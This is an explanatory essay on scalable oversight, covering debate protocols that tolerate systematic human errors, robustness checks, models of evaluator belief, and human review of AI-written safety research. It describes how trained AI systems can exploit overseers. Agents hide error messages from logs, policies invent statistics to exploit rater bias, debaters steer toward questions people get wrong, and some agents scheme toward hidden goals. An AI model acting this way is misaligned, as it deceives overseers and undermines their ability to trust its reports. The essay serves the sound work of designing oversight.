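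Under the non-adversarial principle, a proposed design rule with the same priority, developers should never run a computation that searches for ways to hurt them. They may still isolate an AI system from the internet, but only as a fallback, much as engineers build a containment shell around a reactor they don't expect to melt down. According to Arbital, how to run the searches people want without also running unwanted ones is a major open problem.

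## How pessimistic an assumption about overseers is justified

By this argument, anyone who relies on an evaluator should treat its errors as if an opponent had placed them, but that leaves open how many errors to assume. If the opponent controls one answer in 100, the other 99 still contain a lot of useful information, but if the opponent controls every answer, there is none.

The table lists five assumptions about a human overseer, starting with the most optimistic. "Ordinary questions" are the ones people normally receive, and "questions after training" are the ones they receive once developers have optimized the AI systems.

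| Assumption | Does the argument support it? | What oversight can still achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Errors are independent noise | No, because some errors persist | Almost anything, by asking repeatedly |
| Errors follow a known model | Only if the model still holds after training | Correct the answers, as far as the model allows |
| A small share of answers to questions after training is wrong, in unknown places | Only if someone checks after training | Establish conclusions that survive any such set of errors |
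| A small share of answers to ordinary questions is wrong, in unknown places | Yes, if someone has measured the share | The same, but seldom on unusual questions |
| Any answer may be wrong | No | Nothing that depends on the overseer |

Independent noise would make oversight easy because it averages out, but errors that recur, or that several people share, do not.

The argument that optimization pressure turns an overseer's honest mistakes into worst-case ones assumes that he is mostly right about ordinary questions. Training changes which questions reach him, but not how he would answer any one of them. Assuming that he may be wrong about anything would make oversight impossible. If we assume nothing about how his answers relate to the truth, they could all be right or all be wrong, and no way of using them works in both cases.

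The fourth assumption is more pessimistic than the third because it allows the overseer to be wrong about every question after training, but it is the one that measurements before training can support. Limiting selection can narrow the gap. If training makes no question more than five times as common, an error rate of 1% can rise to 5% at most.

### Letting the critic overwrite answers

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* develops a debate procedure for handling human errors whose locations are unknown. It starts with a computation that would reach a safe answer from people's answers to a huge number of small questions. The computation is too long to run in full, so two AI debaters argue about its result, and people answer only the few questions needed to settle the argument.

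The post treats the human as a random function H. For each question x, H(x) is a probability distribution over answers, since the same person may answer differently on different days. The computation can deal with this randomness by asking often enough. If people are systematically wrong about some questions, it has to reach its result through other questions. This is a lot to ask of a computation, so the post looks for a debate procedure that is safe under a limited assumption about errors:

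$$\Pr_{x\sim\mu}\,[H\text{ is wrong about }x]\le\varepsilon.$$

Here μ is some distribution of questions, and ε is a small number such as 1%. The assumption doesn't specify which questions people get wrong. If developers know that people get certain questions wrong, they would have to deal with those errors separately.

One debater, Alice, argues that a statement is true, and the other, Bob, argues that it is false. Bob chooses a rule that marks at most a fraction ε of the questions in μ. Whenever the debate reaches a marked question, he can replace the human's answer with any other. When both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win if and only if she has an argument that survives every set of errors of that size.

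Suppose Alice's claim is true if at least 50 of 99 questions have the answer "yes". People are wrong about at most ten of the questions, and Bob may overwrite ten answers.

If the claim is false, at most 49 of the correct answers are "yes". People's mistakes might raise the number of "yes" answers to 59, but Bob can overwrite the ten mistaken answers and bring it back to 49. If the claim is true and 70 of the correct answers are "yes", mistakes might lower the number to 60 and Bob might lower it further to 50, which is still enough for Alice. If only 69 are "yes", the number could fall to 49, and she would lose although she is right.

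The rule therefore protects against false claims but also causes some true ones to be rejected. This is most likely when every step of the argument matters. If a claim depends on ten steps and Bob may overwrite the answer about any one of them, he always wins.

### Steering towards the errors

In this example, the limit of ten applied to the questions in the debate itself. The post warns that the choice of μ matters a great deal, because trained debaters may steer towards strange questions. Suppose people normally receive a million different questions, equally often, and are wrong about 1% of them. They are then wrong about 10,000 questions, and a debate needs only 99. If skilled debaters find 99 of those 10,000, people could get every question in the debate wrong and still be right about 99% of ordinary questions.

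Bob's power to overwrite answers can deal with this if his 1% limit applies to ordinary questions. He can then overwrite the answers to all 99 strange questions and stay well within the limit, so Alice can't use people's answers to them to win, whether those answers are right or wrong. If the limit applies to the questions in the debate, he can't overwrite even one of the 99. More true claims then win, but the procedure is safe only if people are right about nearly all the strange questions, and their record on ordinary questions doesn't show that they are.

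A full list of marked questions would be far too long, so the post suggests implementing Bob's rule by saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, before the debate. For each question, the debaters ask a fresh copy of Cliff whether to mark it, so his answers can't depend on how the debate has gone. The organisers can test Cliff on random questions from μ to check that he doesn't mark too many.

The weakness of this scheme is that Cliff must work out in advance which answers Bob will need to overwrite. Limited computing power causes a similar problem, because Bob can then mark only questions that fit a rule he can compute. For example, he might mark every question about confident but unsourced statistics and miss errors scattered without a pattern.

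### Objections to the limit

Wei Dai, a commenter on the post, asked how anyone could choose ε. The post calls for an assumption that experiments can verify, but for many of the questions we would want to ask people, nobody has correct answers to compare with theirs.

Geoffrey Irving of the AI Security Institute suggested two ways to set ε. Sometimes a team with more expertise and time can answer more accurately, and comparing its answers with the usual ones gives some idea of ε, provided that μ is known. Otherwise, developers could raise ε until the system stops making progress on the tasks they care about, then lower it a little. He acknowledged that this second method chooses ε to preserve progress on those tasks rather than to ensure safety, and said it was not "amazing".

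The second method could give the same ε for very different overseers. In the earlier example, if people answer "yes" to about 70 of the 99 questions for most useful claims, developers would find that they can let Bob overwrite about 20 answers, whether 3 or 30 of people's answers were wrong. A similar difficulty appears in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), which studies agents whose reward may be wrong. One of its remedies is a quantilizing agent with a fixed threshold, and it leaves open when such an agent could adjust the threshold itself.

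Wei Dai also asked which claims have arguments that survive an ε-fraction of errors, and gave an example suggesting that there may be few such claims. He replaced the human with an oracle that reports whether any given computer program will eventually stop. Suppose Alice and Bob debate whether one particular program stops, and μ weights all programs equally. Only a tiny fraction of the oracle's answers are relevant to that program, so Bob can overwrite all of them. Alice then can't win unless she can prove the answer without the oracle.

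Irving's reply did not address this case. The objection seems right whenever μ is very broad and the debate is narrow, but it is weaker if the limit applies to the questions a particular argument uses.

### Counting errors within the argument

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) take that approach in *How to Avoid Debate*. They use one AI system instead of two because they doubt that developers can count on having two equally able debaters, one of whom is truthful. They call a computation robust if its result stays the same when any small fraction of the answers it uses is wrong. Verifying such a result doesn't require checking every answer. If the result can be wrong only when more than 10% of the answers are wrong, 30 random checks would find a wrong answer at least 96% of the time when the result is wrong.

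The checks compare the system's reported answers with what people say, so they reveal when the system misreports people's judgements but not when those judgements are wrong. Robustness also gives some protection against human mistakes, as long as these stay below the same 10%. Chen and colleagues suggest making a computation more robust by rephrasing questions or by asking several people and taking the majority answer. This helps less if people make the same mistakes, as the programmers in Wen and colleagues' experiment partly did.

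Some computations don't allow this shortcut. Chen and colleagues cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that one system cannot efficiently convince a checker of every result that depends on an oracle's answers. If a single wrong answer can change the result, the checker has to verify every answer.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a debate protocol in which arguments of this kind lose automatically. Alice divides her claim into smaller ones, and Bob either shows that the division is too sensitive to errors or picks one of the smaller claims to continue with. The paper's example is a claim that is true if most of 99 published papers are correct and support it.

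If Alice states that 66 papers support the claim when fewer than 50 do, at least 17 of the 66 are false examples, so Bob has about a one in four chance of catching her by checking one at random. If she states that exactly 50 papers support it, there may be only one false example, and his chance then falls to one in 50. Li and colleagues let Bob object to such a narrow margin, and Alice then loses even if all 50 papers support the claim.

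The sensitivity of a division is roughly the reciprocal of Bob's chance, so it is 4 in the first case and 50 in the second. In a debate with d rounds, each with sensitivity ρ, his chance of finding a false claim is at least 1/ρᵈ. With three rounds, he would need about 190 debates to have a 95% chance of catching Alice if ρ is 4, but about 370,000 if ρ is 50.

Li and colleagues prove that no other protocol can do substantially better than debate if it uses people only as a source of answers and assumes nothing about how they judge. Their guarantee also assumes that the human judges the last small claim correctly. They conclude that extending debate to more problems will require assumptions about human judgement.

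### Modelling the errors

A model of when and how people go wrong would supply such assumptions. In another comment on the AI Security Institute's post, Roger Dearnaley called for a much richer theory of human error than a single number. People make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or facing a task beyond their skills. Many of these mistakes are close to random, but manipulation can produce errors in a predictable direction. Dearnaley proposed using AI systems to help research these errors, although the systems would first have to be aligned well enough to do so honestly.

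*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models evaluators who see only part of what an AI system did. In its main example, an agent installs software and can hide error messages from the log that the evaluator reads. The evaluator marks the agent down if an installation visibly fails, but if the log contains no error, he may think the agent never tried. An evaluator who isn't suspicious enough therefore rewards the agent for hiding its failures.

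The model assumes that he values a log o by averaging over everything that might have happened:

$$V(o)=\sum_s B(s\mid o)\,G(s),$$

where G(s) is the true value of a course of events s and B(s | o) is the probability he gives it after reading the log. Ordinary training favours the policy whose logs have the highest V, which may not be the policy with the highest G.

Lang and colleagues prove that if each course of events always produces the same log, a policy that looks best without being best must have at least one of two faults: the evaluator overestimates it more than they would overestimate the best policy, or it sacrifices quality to avoid being underestimated. Suspicious overseers can also make a policy worse, by causing the second fault. In one example, a successful installation leaves no message, and an evaluator who distrusts silence teaches the agent to write long logs that nobody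 wants to read.

Developers who know what the evaluator believes can sometimes infer what he wants from his feedback. Lang and colleagues tested this with a simulated evaluator in four settings. Ordinary training found the wrong policy in all four, while training that accounted for the evaluator's beliefs found the right one in three. The researchers attribute one of these successes to luck, because the feedback in that setting was not enough to fully determine what the evaluator wanted.

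Such ambiguity can remain even with a perfect model of the evaluator's beliefs. Suppose a log reports a successful installation, and the evaluator thinks the agent is equally likely to have switched off error messages first or left them on. If he values the log at 6, he may value both cases at 6, or he may value hiding the messages at 12 and leaving them on at 0. If no other log separates the two cases, his feedback fits both interpretations, and a developer who adopts the second will train the agent to hide errors.

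People do not normally assign probabilities to entire courses of events. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) therefore describes an evaluator's beliefs as a list of features, such as whether a program is valid and whether it has a security hole. Suppose a reviewer gives 5 marks to a valid program because he misses its security hole. If he has never noticed a hole in any program, we can't tell from his marks how much he dislikes security holes, and even a reward model that gives higher scores to programs with security holes would fit his marks.

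If the reviewer then notices a hole in another valid program and gives it −5, a developer can infer that he deducts 10 marks for a hole, so the first program is worth −5 by his own standards. His mistake does no harm here only because the developer knows about it.

Lang and Forré accept that nobody can specify an evaluator's beliefs exactly. They prove that a broader model can replace the exact one if it can represent every combination of values and feedback that the exact model allows, and if the feedback is rich enough to leave no ambiguity within the broader model. A broader model is more likely to meet the first condition, but it may leave more interpretations open. They tentatively propose building such a model from the internal features of a large AI model, but they have not tested this.

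Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people tell signals from noise, offers a much simpler error model. It measures how well a judge separates true claims from false ones by

$$d'=z(\text{share of true claims accepted})-z(\text{share of false claims accepted}),$$

where z converts a share into the corresponding number of standard deviations on a normal curve. A judge who accepts 84% of true claims and 16% of false ones has a d′ of about 2. Another judge who accepts 98% of true claims and 50% of false ones has about the same d′. The second judge is just as good at telling them apart but far more lenient, so making her stricter could remove most of her false approvals. A judge with a low d′ needs better information or more help.

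For debate, the proposal is to measure the judge's d′ and confidence on each small claim while a debater trained on psychological experiments tries to exploit known biases. A third model would flag claims that seem likely to mislead, but no one yet knows whether any model can recognise such claims reliably in long arguments. Researchers also need claims with known answers to calculate d′, and a judge's d′ may be lower for the claims that debaters choose after training.

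### Whether training exploits flaws in the error model

Correcting a score for a known error leaves whatever the error model missed. If b(y) is the overseer's persistent error on an output y, and developers subtract their estimate b̂(y), the corrected score is

$$q(y)+b(y)-\hat b(y).$$

Training can therefore exploit the remaining error, b(y) − b̂(y), just as it could exploit b(y) before. Suppose developers find that a rater gives confident answers 2 extra marks, and they subtract 2 marks from every confident answer. If she gives 5 extra marks to the few confident answers that contain invented statistics, those answers keep a 3-mark advantage, so a policy can still gain by inventing statistics, though no longer from a confident tone alone.

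Some remaining errors do not have serious consequences. If the corrected score is never wrong by more than half a mark in either direction, the highest-scoring output is at most one mark worse than the best one available, however long the search. A model that is accurate only on average gives no such guarantee, because selection may find the rare outputs on which it is far off.

Lang and colleagues prove that if the feedback leaves no ambiguity, a small enough error in what we assume the evaluator believes causes at most a proportionate error in the inferred values. This also limits how much worse the resulting policy can be. But the error must be small across all the evaluator's beliefs, including those about logs he rarely sees. Developers who estimate his beliefs from a sample of judgements will usually know only that their model is accurate on average.

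A small mistake about how much a reviewer notices can cause a large mistake about what he values. Suppose a security improvement is worth 10 marks to a reviewer, but he notices only 10% of it and so adds 1 mark. A developer who assumes the reviewer notices 5% will infer that the improvement is worth 20 marks. If the reviewer notices all of it and the developer assumes 95%, the inferred value is about 10.5. The developer's assumption is off by 5 percentage points in both cases, but only in the first does it double the inferred value. Error models are therefore least dependable for qualities that people can barely perceive, which are also the qualities for which overseers most need correction.

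A flawed model can still be better than none. The rater's exploitable advantage fell from 5 marks to 3, and a policy may never learn to invent statistics. But developers can't assume it is safe to optimize the corrected scores without limit. They would have to check the policy's new outputs for errors the model missed, then update the model, as with fresh judgements during training.

### Pessimism for the sake of generality

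Researchers may also make a pessimistic assumption without believing it. In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, Shlegeris distinguishes this from the case where something is optimizing against us, and compares it to cryptography. The inventors of public-key cryptography asked how two people could communicate privately if an eavesdropper read every message between them. They did not need to believe this was common. A method that works against a constant eavesdropper also works against an occasional one, and if no method had worked, they would have learned that people must keep eavesdroppers out in some other way.

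A researcher designing a debate can assume that errors fall in the worst places, because a solution would also cover errors that fall at random. She doesn't have to show that training concentrates errors. If someone objects that her assumption is far-fetched, she can agree and keep working, provided that the assumption hasn't made the problem impossible to solve. A developer who tells the public that a trained system probably exploits its overseers can't give that answer, because this is a claim about what has happened and needs evidence.

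Mary Phuong, who commented on a draft of Shlegeris's post, distinguished between the question of when we should believe that things will go badly and the question of when we should concentrate on the possibility that they will. Other reasons Shlegeris lists apply only to the second question. For example, someone might work on 100 ways in which training could fail, each with a probability of only 0.5%. If they are independent, there is a 39% chance that at least one will happen.

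The comparison with cryptography is limited. Encryption protects a message just as well when nobody is listening, and it usually adds little overhead. But letting Bob overwrite answers makes true claims lose even when people make no mistakes. In the table, which uses the earlier debate about 99 questions, Bob may overwrite as many answers as people are assumed to get wrong.

| Wrong answers allowed for | Correct "yes" answers needed to guarantee that a true claim wins |
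|---|---|
| 0 | 50 |
| 5 | 60 |
| 10 | 70 |
| 20 | 90 |
| 25 | Impossible |

If people were always right, every true claim would win without the rule. With an allowance of ten, a claim needs 60 "yes" answers to be sure of winning, even if Bob's overwriting is the only source of error. With an allowance of 25 to cover both human mistakes and overwriting, no claim is sure to win, although people would still answer three-quarters of the questions correctly. A method that solves the hard case also keeps false claims out in the easy cases, but it may miss answers that a less cautious method would find.

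If Alice can't win under a pessimistic assumption about overseers, her claim may be false, or it may be true but supported only by an argument with a narrow margin. Developers who treat every such defeat as a warning will therefore reject some useful work. But if they lower the allowance for overseers' mistakes until the claims they prefer win, they give up the protection that the assumption provided.

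### Human review of AI-written safety research

Bowkis and colleagues apply the argument to a plan in which AI agents do an increasing share of the research meant to keep their successors safe. At each stage, the agents and human researchers estimate the probability that the next agent is *scheming*, meaning that it pursues a hidden objective. If the estimate is low enough, developers deploy the next agent, which then helps assess the one after it. Bowkis and colleagues set aside the possibility that the current agents are scheming and ask whether honest research could still produce a dangerously wrong estimate.

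They expect that it could, because much of the work has no clear criteria for success and people judge it with systematic errors. For instance, someone has to decide how much an experiment on a small model deliberately trained to misbehave reveals about a far more capable one. If agents learn to do such work from human approval, they will tend to make the mistakes that people approve of, and later human reviewers will tend to miss those mistakes too.

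Human researchers make such mistakes too. Most physicists of the 19th century believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, until experiments and a new theory persuaded them otherwise. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research can't rely on this kind of correction, because the first clear sign of a mistake might be a misaligned system that developers have already deployed.

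Reviewers can check a proof or rerun an experiment, and their verdicts on such work are often reliable. Their record on more open questions is a weaker guide to how well they will judge AI-written papers, especially if it comes from research written by people. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to make unfamiliar kinds of mistakes and to produce so much work that reviewers have to hurry. An error rate measured on human papers would then cover ordinary questions, while the safety of the plan depends on the error rate for papers the AI writes after training.

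Researchers could measure the second rate on problems whose answers are known. Bowkis and colleagues suggest tasks that an expert can judge but a non-expert can't, and finished research projects whose results the agents have not seen. If reviewers approved 5% of the wrong conclusions in such a test, developers would have a starting point for the allowance in a debate. But the test would cover only solved problems, and reviewers may do worse on unsolved ones.

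Counting wrong papers can also understate the danger. Suppose ten papers each conclude that the next agent isn't scheming, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. But if they all depend on one theory of how AI agents behave, and there is a 10% chance that the theory is false in a way that makes all ten wrong, then the chance that they are all wrong is at least 10%.

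In a debate that required six of the ten papers to be right, the conclusion would easily hold if Bob could overwrite only one verdict, but it would not hold if there were a mistake about the shared theory. If Alice had to defend the theory as a separate claim, the whole argument would depend on that claim, and a rule like that of Li and colleagues would reject the argument as too sensitive. Bowkis and colleagues think existing debate methods don't yet handle this problem, because these methods combine answers by simple logic, while a safety assessment combines uncertain estimates that may all be wrong for the same reason.

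One response is to let an agent choose a few key papers for people to study closely, but the assessment then depends on the agent's judgement of which papers matter. Bowkis and colleagues also propose that agents condense a large body of research into a few new studies. A separate agent would try to predict the original conclusions from these studies alone, to test how well the studies preserve them. Reviewers would have fewer hidden connections to find, though a mistake common to all the original research could survive in the condensed version.

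Bowkis and colleagues have not measured how often reviewers would miss such mistakes, and the experiments with leaky test suites show that selection doesn't always make false approvals more common. Given this evidence, a developer could reasonably trust reviewers with most AI-written research. The final assessment needs a stricter standard because a single false approval could do so much harm. If deploying a scheming agent were 1,000 times as bad as delaying a safe one, deployment would be worthwhile only if the probability of scheming were below about 0.1%. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the assessment depends on a false shared assumption, and a 20% chance that the agent is scheming if it does. Even if the reviewers are right about everything else, the probability of scheming is then 0.2%, twice the limit.
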